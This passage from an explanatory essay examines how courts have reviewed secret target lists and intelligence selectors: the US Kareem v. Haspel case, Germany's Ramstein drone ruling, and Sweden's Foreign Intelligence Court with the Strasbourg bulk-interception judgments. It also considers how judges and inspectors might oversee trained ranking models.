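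Collyer was right that an agency can suspect someone without planning to kill him. But the people who configure the system choose whether a score leads to a listing, and only the government knew what they had chosen. Zaidan could not get into court without that information, which he needed the court's help to obtain.

She thought Kareem did have standing. At this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged are true and asks whether the claim is plausible. Syrian forces might have carried out the five strikes, but so might the United States, and she didn't have to decide which was more likely.

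She then dismissed three of Kareem's six claims as political questions. One was that officials had broken Obama's guidance. The guidance specified who had to review a nomination but, as she read it, set no test that a nominee had to meet, so she had no standard for reviewing the decision. By contrast, the law on designating foreign terrorist organisations lists the findings that officials must make and lets the organisation appeal to a court. On this reasoning, judges can review less when the government's criteria for a list are vaguer.

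The constitutional claims survived, including Kareem's claim to a right to be heard before his government decided to kill him. Collyer stressed that he wanted to give accurate information about himself to officials who made listing decisions in or near Washington by a set procedure. He was not asking her to judge a strike. She also relied on his American citizenship, so her ruling would have done little for foreigners with no substantial connection to the United States, who presumably make up most of such a list.

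### The state secrets ruling

The two sides negotiated for two months. The government offered to read a written submission from Kareem, but he declined and asked to see the information it already had so he could rebut it. He then requested evidence on whether the United States had targeted him and why, what process it had used, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. The government claimed the state secrets privilege.

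Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, argued in public and secret declarations that people who learn they are targets can change their habits and escape, and that an answer could expose sources and methods. In September 2019 Collyer, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, accepted the claim and dismissed the case. By then it was called *Kareem v. Haspel*, after Kareem and the head of the CIA, Gina Haspel.

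Collyer had read the secret declarations, but the law did not require her to examine the evidence behind them, and her opinion does not describe any. Even she may never have learned how the government chose its targets. She held that once a court accepts the privilege in a civil case, it is absolute, however much the plaintiff needs the information. In a criminal trial, the government must disclose evidence material to the defence, with suitable protections, or drop the charges, so Kareem would have had a stronger right to see the evidence if the United States had prosecuted him for terrorism.

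### The appeal

Kareem appealed, and in January 2021 he lost on a different ground. Henderson (2021), writing for a three-judge panel in *Kareem v. Haspel*, held that Kareem had never had standing. Many forces were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo in 2016, including Syria's and Russia's, and nothing in the complaint tied a particular strike to the United States. His strongest claim was that a Hellfire missile, a type that US drones carry, had destroyed his team's vehicle, but his lawyer conceded at the hearing that nobody could yet be certain what kind of missile it was. Even if it was American, it hit a vehicle he was not in while other people were nearby, so it would not show that he was the target.

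The judges thought it more likely that Syria's government or its allies were responsible, since two strikes hit an organisation that publicised the rebels' views. Henderson wrote that if such allegations were enough, anyone with a phone, some contact with militants and several explosions nearby could bring the same claim.

On the facts, this is more convincing than Collyer's view. But it leaves people on a secret list with almost no way to sue, because someone under a missile attack can rarely identify who fired. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion from defence work because the Pentagon had announced it, but nobody announces who is on a secret target list. Kareem had been attacked but had no document like Zaidan's, and Zaidan had not been attacked.

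The appeals court also set aside the 2019 dismissal without deciding whether it was right, so no higher court has ruled in this case on whether the state secrets privilege can defeat a citizen's claim to a hearing before his government kills him. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2021 and gave no reason, as Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* reports. Clive Stafford Smith, a former lawyer for the journalists, told SPYSCAPE that he had not brought another such case, but that this one had at least stopped the United States from trying to kill Kareem. Nobody can check that claim without an official admission that Kareem was ever a target.

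### The Ramstein ruling

A German court came closer to examining how the United States chooses targets. In August 2012 a US drone strike killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. A US court dismissed their relatives' suit as a political question without examining whether the strike was legal, according to the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. The family also sued Germany, which hosts the US air base at Ramstein.

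A satellite relay station at Ramstein passes control data to the drones. The United States told Germany's defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany raised no objection (Frau and Brunner, *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, 2026). ECCHR, a human rights group that backed the family, argues in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the United States cannot steer drones over Yemen in real time without data sent through Ramstein.

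A court in Cologne dismissed the case. In 2019 an appeals court in Münster ordered the German government to make sure the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that order in 2020 because it thought German diplomacy had done enough.

On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core of the law of armed conflict, even in cases with a foreign element. This can become a concrete duty to protect particular people, including foreigners abroad whom another state endangers, if two conditions hold:

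- The case has a sufficient connection to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the international rules that protect life. The court wants weighty evidence that such violations are to be feared, not merely possible.

The family lost because the judges found no such danger. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), the evidence did not show that the United States used unacceptable criteria to choose its targets. *Ramstein landmark ruling*, from heise online, reports that civilian deaths alone did not prove a systematic violation. The judges also gave considerable weight to the German government's reading of international law, which they will follow if it is defensible.

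Critics object mainly to this deference. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* argues that the court did not properly apply the standards it had just set. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) argues that the court missed a chance to give the duty practical force, although the court had accepted for the first time that such a duty could exist when another state causes the danger abroad.

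Both the American and the German courts rejected the family's case, but only the German judges asked whether the targeting criteria were lawful. Their test is better suited to challenging how a system is configured than to challenging single mistakes. A definition of "militant" that includes rescue workers, or a cut-off that officers know to be wrong for one person in ten, affects everyone the system scores, so it could be evidence of a systematic violation. But a family in Yemen has no obvious way to obtain that evidence, and German judges cannot order the Pentagon to supply it.

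The ruling has not yet helped later complainants much. In February 2026 the same court rejected a complaint from a Palestinian in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. It held that the duty to protect does not normally entitle an individual to demand a particular measure, according to ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026).

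### Whether courts should review target lists

Supporters of review argue first that a listed person has no other independent body to turn to. The journalists pointed out that the United States has no administrative procedure for contesting a place on the Kill List, Courthouse News reported. It does let organisations contest their designation as terrorists. ZNetwork's *How do you get off the US kill list?* reports that a federal judge in Oregon found in 2014 that people on the no-fly list had no meaningful way to challenge their listing, which violated their right to due process. In an earlier case, the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American member of al-Qaeda, sued to prevent his son's killing. Judge John Bates asked in 2010 why the government needed a court's approval to listen to an American's calls abroad but not to kill him, though he dismissed the case.

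The government's best argument is the need for secrecy. If it told everyone not on the list that they were safe, the others could infer from its silence that they were targets. This is a good reason to withhold a name but a weaker one to keep a false-alarm rate from a judge with a security clearance, because a courier who learns that the program misses half of all couriers still doesn't know whether it has identified him.

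Obama's guidance had senior officials from several agencies review each nomination, so there was time for someone else to look at the file too, although speed matters when a launcher is about to fire. A court would find it much harder to keep up with a system that adds hundreds of names a day, as Lavender's users described. It could realistically examine only the system's method and a sample of its results.

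Judges also know little about military intelligence. They may well be unable to decide whether a man in Idlib is dangerous, but they regularly hear experts argue over the reliability of DNA tests, and a program's error rate is a similar question. Deciding what error rate is acceptable is less a matter for experts, and if Congress and the president set no limit, a judge would have to invent one.

The constitutional objection to court review is that the president commands the military. Stephen Elliott, a Justice Department lawyer, argued at the 2018 hearing that the Kill List was a matter for the executive alone, according to Courthouse News. Voters can remove a president who chooses targets badly, but they can't remove a federal judge. This is a strong argument against letting judges choose targets, but a weaker one against Kareem's request, because officials could have heard him out and still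 kept him on the list.

### Proposed remedies

Kareem asked Collyer to let lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence, as they can in criminal trials. She refused because the rules on classified evidence in criminal cases do not apply to civil ones. Congress could extend them. A cleared lawyer could establish, for example, whether a listing rested on a SKYNET score alone, but could not discuss the evidence with the client. Zaidan's file might contain a trip to Peshawar that looked suspicious, and only he could explain that he had gone there for an interview. He could reduce this problem by giving the lawyer a full account of his travels before the lawyer opened the file. The government's offer to read a submission from Kareem would have let him give such an account, but no independent person would have compared it with the evidence.

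Closed hearings would let a judge question officials in private. In 2013 some US senators suggested a secret court for killings abroad, modelled on the court that approves surveillance. Such a court could review listings in advance, much as Sweden's court reviews the search terms used in signals intelligence. But if it heard only from the government, it might approve nearly everything, and its approval would make a poor listing look sounder than it was.

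Review after a strike avoids part of the secrecy problem, because the target can no longer escape, and it does not delay the operation. In 2013 Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, recommended damages suits to a House committee, arguing that judges were better suited to hearing them than to approving strikes in advance. Existing law offers little basis for such suits. After a US drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in Yemen in 2011, the government admitted that it had targeted him, and his father sued the officials responsible. Collyer held that the courts could hear such a case, but dismissed it because she would not extend the right to claim damages from federal officials to a new situation. A statute could create that right. Later review would not protect someone like Kareem, who sued to avoid being killed.

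Families could also receive compensation without a lawsuit. In the 2019 ruling, Collyer quoted an earlier decision that left it to Congress to decide whether to compensate people injured in the pursuit of national security. After American missiles destroyed a Sudanese factory in 1998, courts dismissed its owners' suit for compensation as a political question, which shows why a statute is needed. A claims office could pay families without revealing how the military had chosen a target. Payments alone would leave the settings unchanged, but if the office also recorded the cause of each error, it could notice when ten payments traced back to the same cut-off.

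## Sweden's signals intelligence: a court that approves search terms in advance

In Sweden, judges review some of the choices behind military intelligence before collection begins. The National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA, from its Swedish name) intercepts foreign communications for the government, the armed forces and parts of the police. It needs permits for all of this interception from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Court, which approves the search terms FRA will use, or at least the kinds of search term.

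### How selectors filter the traffic

FRA is a civilian agency under the defence ministry. It has listened to radio signals since 1942 and intercepted cable traffic since 2009. Telecoms companies must bring all cable traffic that crosses Sweden's border to agreed handover points. FRA receives only part of it, through particular "bearers", which are roughly the individual fibres in a cable. Its computers compare this traffic with a list of selectors and collect what matches. FRA then decrypts and translates the material, analysts search it for intelligence, and FRA reports to the authority that requested the intelligence.

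The law allows only this automatic method for cable interception, so a message that matches no selector should never reach an analyst. FRA may not intercept messages between two people who are both in Sweden, with a few exceptions, such as foreign military personnel.

The Swedish government's bill *Signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (2026) explains that selectors represent the people, organisations, platforms or technical systems that FRA wants to follow. Suppose the Swedish armed forces want to know where a neighbouring country keeps missile launchers like the one on the forest road. FRA could search for the telephone number of the launcher unit's headquarters, which might return 40 messages a day, nearly all relevant. It could also search for the word "launcher", which might return 20,000, including news reports and engineers' emails. If the unit hires a haulage firm that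 also moves cranes, a search for the firm's number would return messages about both launchers and cranes.

Choosing among these selectors is a configuration choice, much like setting a threshold. Searching for the headquarters' number would miss a launcher crew that never phones headquarters, while searching for the word would bring in communications from thousands of people with no connection to the unit. The bill is based on the assumption that a more precise selector generally means less intrusion overall. But the most precise selectors, such as a personal phone number, also intrude most on the person they identify. FRA may therefore use a selector directly linked to a particular person only if doing so is of exceptional importance to its work.

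### An application to the court

FRA can't begin a search on its own initiative. The government, its central offices, the armed forces, the Security Police or the police's national operations department must first issue a directive describing what they need to know, and the directive may not concern only one particular person. FRA then applies to the court. Under the amended act that took effect on 1 August 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2008:717) om signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (2026), the application must state:

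- the mission, the directive behind it and why FRA needs the information
- the cable bearers FRA wants to use, with an overview of any other interception
- the selectors or categories of selectors
- how long the permit should last
- anything else FRA wants the court to consider

The court can grant the permit only if no less intrusive method would work and the value of the expected information clearly outweighs the intrusion on privacy. It can decide a case with its president, who is a permanent judge, and two members with specialist knowledge. A privacy representative, who must be a current or former judge or lawyer, normally attends. The representative can read the whole file and comment on it, but represents the public's privacy in general rather than a particular client. The people whose messages FRA wants to collect don't know about the hearing, so they can't tell the court, for example,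 that a number belongs to a haulage firm.

A permit lasts at most six months, and the court can renew it for up to six months at a time after a fresh examination. To use a selector that the permit does not cover, FRA must apply again. The court's president can decide simple requests of this kind alone, unless the selector is directly linked to a person. In the American port example, by contrast, a sergeant could, without asking anyone, add a rule that relabelled launchers as cranes.

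In urgent cases the head of FRA or a deputy can issue the permit. FRA must tell the court immediately. If the court cancels the permit, FRA must destroy what it has collected under that permit. Nobody can appeal the court's decisions.

### What the inspectorate checks

A second body, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, controls the bearers at the handover points and connects FRA only to those listed in the permit. This is a stronger control than a contract term, because FRA can't receive traffic from a bearer the inspectorate hasn't connected. FRA applies the selectors itself, so the inspectorate has to check them afterwards. It also examines what FRA has reported to others and whether FRA has destroyed the material it should have. If FRA has gone beyond a permit, the inspectorate can order it to stop collecting or to destroy the material.

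The fullest public account of these inspections is in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). Between 2009 and 2017 the inspectorate carried out 102 inspections, which led to 15 opinions to FRA and one to the government. No inspection gave it reason to stop an operation or order material destroyed. From 2010 to 2014 it examined the use of selectors 17 times and issued one opinion on them. It also handled 132 requests from people who wanted to know whether FRA had unlawfully intercepted their messages, and found nothing unlawful.

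These figures could reflect a careful agency or an inspectorate that looks at the wrong things. Sweden's National Audit Office found in 2015 that FRA took the inspectorate's suggestions seriously, but it criticised the inspectorate for documenting its inspections poorly and setting no clear goals for them. Without good records, it is hard to know how many selectors the 17 examinations covered or how the inspectors chose them.

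### The Strasbourg judgments

Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation that brings human rights cases, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2008. It could not show that FRA had read its messages, but the court examined the system because the existence of secret bulk interception can itself interfere with privacy. The foundation therefore avoided the obstacle that ended Kareem's case. A smaller chamber found no violation in 2018, but in May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest body, found one by 15 votes to 2.

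The judges did not forbid bulk interception. They saw it as a process that intrudes further on privacy at each step, from the first capture of traffic through the use of selectors to an analyst's reading and the final report. They therefore required "end-to-end safeguards":

- The authorities must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate.
- A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the start, knowing its purpose and the bearers likely to be used.
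- An independent authority must supervise each stage, and the intelligence service must keep detailed records for it.
- There must be an independent review afterwards, with reasoned and binding decisions.

The hardest question was how much the authorising body must know about selectors. The Dutch government had told the judges that having to explain or justify selectors in advance would seriously restrict bulk interception. A British tribunal had earlier said that listing them would "unnecessarily undermine and limit the operation of the warrant". The judges accepted that listing every selector might be impossible, because services use so many and have to change them. But they required the authorisation to identify at least the types or categories of selectors, since selectors determine which messages an analyst may read. Before using a selector linked to an identifiable person, the service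 must also record a justification and have someone inside the service check it objectively.

The same judges applied this rule to Britain in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, decided the same day. The court found a violation on three grounds: a minister had authorised the interception, warrant applications had not included the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to individuals had needed no prior internal approval. But it accepted Britain's rules for requesting intelligence from foreign services, according to *UK surveillance regime* (2021), a summary published by the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto).

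Sweden passed the tests that Britain failed. The judges were satisfied with the independence of the Foreign Intelligence Court, its advance review and the role of the privacy representative. They also thought the law described the permitted purposes clearly enough and the inspectorate had the powers it needed. But they noted that the Foreign Intelligence Court may struggle to judge proportionality when it sees only categories of selectors, or several thousand selectors written as technical combinations of numbers or letters. Nobody had explained to the judges how that court handled selectors linked to individuals in practice.

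The three failings that led to the violation all concerned later steps. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. FRA did not have to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad. When someone complained, the inspectorate might have to judge operations it had itself supervised, and it gave no reasons for its decisions.

Some critics think the court conceded too much. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with those who call the two judgments a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". Milford (2021), a barrister who acted for the British government, explains the result by noting that states have wide discretion over whether to run bulk interception and what type, but less over the safeguards. The criticism is fair in that the judgments don't require any state to stop bulk interception.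 But they do require an outside body to see part of the configuration before it is used, which no American rule requires for the Maven Smart System.

### How Sweden has changed the law

Sweden responded to each failing:

| Failing | Change | In force |
|---|---|---|
| No general duty to destroy irrelevant material | FRA must destroy irrelevant recordings, whether or not they contain personal data | 1 July 2024 |
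| No duty to weigh privacy before sharing abroad | FRA may not transfer personal data if the intrusion would be disproportionate | 1 July 2024 |
| The inspectorate's dual role and unexplained decisions | A separate panel within the inspectorate handles complaints and must give reasons | 1 January 2025 |

The third repair is the weakest because the new panel still belongs to the inspectorate and the reasons it gives may reveal little. The government has long held that people FRA has not intercepted should get the same answer as people it has intercepted lawfully, which is that nothing improper has happened. Otherwise a foreign agent could use complaints to find out what Sweden knows. This precaution is sensible, but it keeps most complainants from assessing the quality of the review.

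The amendments of August 2026 mostly widened FRA's powers. FRA may now collect stored data as well as signals in transit, intercept signals during exercises, and collect domestic messages in emergencies that threaten life or could cause extensive destruction of property. Parliament also abolished FRA's duty to notify people it had targeted with personal selectors. That duty had provided little protection in practice. According to Sweden's data protection authority, FRA had never notified anyone by 2010, because of secrecy.

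A separate law weakens oversight more seriously in wartime. If Sweden is at war, an FRA official grants the permits instead of the court, FRA controls the bearers itself, and the inspectorate does not carry out its checks until the emergency has ended. The government can also apply these rules when war threatens, but they lapse unless parliament approves them in time. Stockholm University objected that the law removes protections that the parties had agreed on in 2008.

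The government wants FRA to work effectively in a war, when the court might be unable to meet. But FRA's head could already issue urgent permits, so speed alone doesn't justify suspending the review that follows. The new law removes the outside checks in wartime, when intercepted messages are most likely to help choose targets.

### Whether a court could approve a trained model

A judge can read a phone number and ask why FRA wants it, but a trained model is harder to examine. A judge who read all the decision trees in the SKYNET program, for example, would learn little about whom it would select.

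Swedish law would also treat such a model differently depending on where FRA used it. If the model picked messages from a cable, it would have to meet the law's requirement for selectors. If it ranked messages that FRA had already collected, the permit might not mention it, because the law does not require permits to specify methods of analysis. But the court can add conditions to protect privacy, and could perhaps use that power to limit how FRA ranks people.

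The Strasbourg judges' reasoning supports such a condition. They wanted categories of selectors approved because selectors determine what analysts may examine. A model's ranking can do the same in practice. Suppose approved selectors collect 100,000 messages a day and analysts can read 2,000. A model that picks the 2,000 influences whose messages analysts read at least as much as the selectors do.

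Retraining the model could also change which messages analysts read after the court has approved a permit. If FRA retrained it every week, it would use about 26 versions during a six-month permit. Suppose the first and last versions ranked the same 100,000 messages and agreed on only 1,400 of the top 2,000. Analysts reading the last version's top 2,000 would see 600 messages that the approved version would have left unread, although no selector had changed. A court could require FRA to compare each new version with the approved one on a fixed sample, and to apply again if, for example, more than a tenth of the selected messages differed.

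The contrast with selectors is easy to exaggerate, though, because a judge who receives 5,000 technical strings can't meaningfully read those either and relies on FRA's description of what they are for. A model's behaviour can be tested, and some of the important facts about it are simple, such as how few known couriers' phones SKYNET was trained on. An application for a model could state the training data, the definition of each category, the threshold, the error rates and the population on which FRA measured them. The court's specialist members could question these figures, although a privacy representative with only legal training might need technical help.

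### What inspectors have been able to verify

Swedish inspectors have examined one automated step, the filter that separates domestic messages from foreign ones. The data protection authority reported in 2010 that FRA had very rarely intercepted domestic messages, but that its methods could not guarantee it never would. In 2011 a committee made up mainly of members of parliament found that staff had to remove by hand the domestic messages the filter missed. It also found that selectors for traffic data, such as who called whom and when, were less specific than those for the content of messages, so FRA could store such data about more people.

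Inspectors can check that filter against where the sender and the recipient were. A model that labels someone a probable courier is harder to check because nobody may ever find out whether the label was right. An inspector could confirm which version of the model FRA used, what data the model received and whether it gives the same score when rerun, but none of this would show that the score was correct.

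These checks depend on good logs. In 2010 and 2016, the data protection authority found no sign that FRA had used personal data for forbidden purposes, but both times it criticised how FRA monitored the logs meant to reveal misuse by staff. FRA has since moved its logs to a central office. It also records analysts' searches, and when an analyst searches a compilation containing personal data, it notes the selectors, the analyst's name and the reason. The Strasbourg judges called it a shortcoming that FRA's internal instructions required such records but the law did not.

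The duty to destroy irrelevant material could make a model harder to inspect. If a model flags a message that an analyst finds worthless, FRA may have to destroy the message at once. This protects the sender but also removes an example of the model's mistakes. FRA could count the rejected messages and record the model version and score for each, without keeping the content or the sender's identity. The inspectorate could then use these records to calculate an error rate.

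The Netherlands addressed automated analysis more directly in its 2017 intelligence act, which required separate permission for some automated analysis of traffic data from bulk interception. A review committee, the CTIVD, inspects the services afterwards. Requiring separate permission is a better starting point for machine learning than approving a list of selectors, because it applies to what a service does with data it already holds. But it gives inspectors no standard for how many mistakes in a ranking are acceptable.

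### Secrecy and later use

As of the 2021 judgment, the Foreign Intelligence Court had never held a public hearing, and its decisions are secret. Inspectors elsewhere in Scandinavia also publish only what secrecy allows. *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), the annual report of Norway's oversight committee, EOS-utvalget, explains that each service received the passages about itself in advance to check for classified information and factual errors. The committee reports to parliament, whereas Denmark's oversight board sends its report on military intelligence to the defence minister first, according to Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste Redegørelse 2025*. The Swedish inspectorate sends its annual report to the government. The government also appoints the inspectorate's board, but the political parties in parliament nominate most of the members.

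The number of selectors that FRA dropped or narrowed during hearings would be a better measure of the Swedish court's strictness than its refusal rate. A low refusal rate could mean that FRA asks only for what it needs, or that the judges approve almost anything. FRA could also withdraw a doubtful selector after a question from the privacy representative, and the court would then record an approval even though the review had worked.

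The larger limit is that a permit covers only collection, while the harm from a targeting mistake comes later. Swedish law forbids the police from using FRA's intelligence reports to investigate crimes, but the signals intelligence act has no comparable rule about choosing military targets. Before FRA sends personal data abroad, it must consider privacy and the recipient's data protection, but that requirement does not address whether an ally will use a phone number to find and attack someone.

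Suppose the court approves the haulage firm's number because the firm moves launchers. FRA passes on a message about a delivery, an officer assumes the load is a launcher, and a missile hits a crane. FRA could have followed the permit exactly, and the inspectorate could confirm that it had. Under the law of armed conflict, the armed forces would be responsible for checking the load, and neither the court nor the privacy representative would have any say in the strike.
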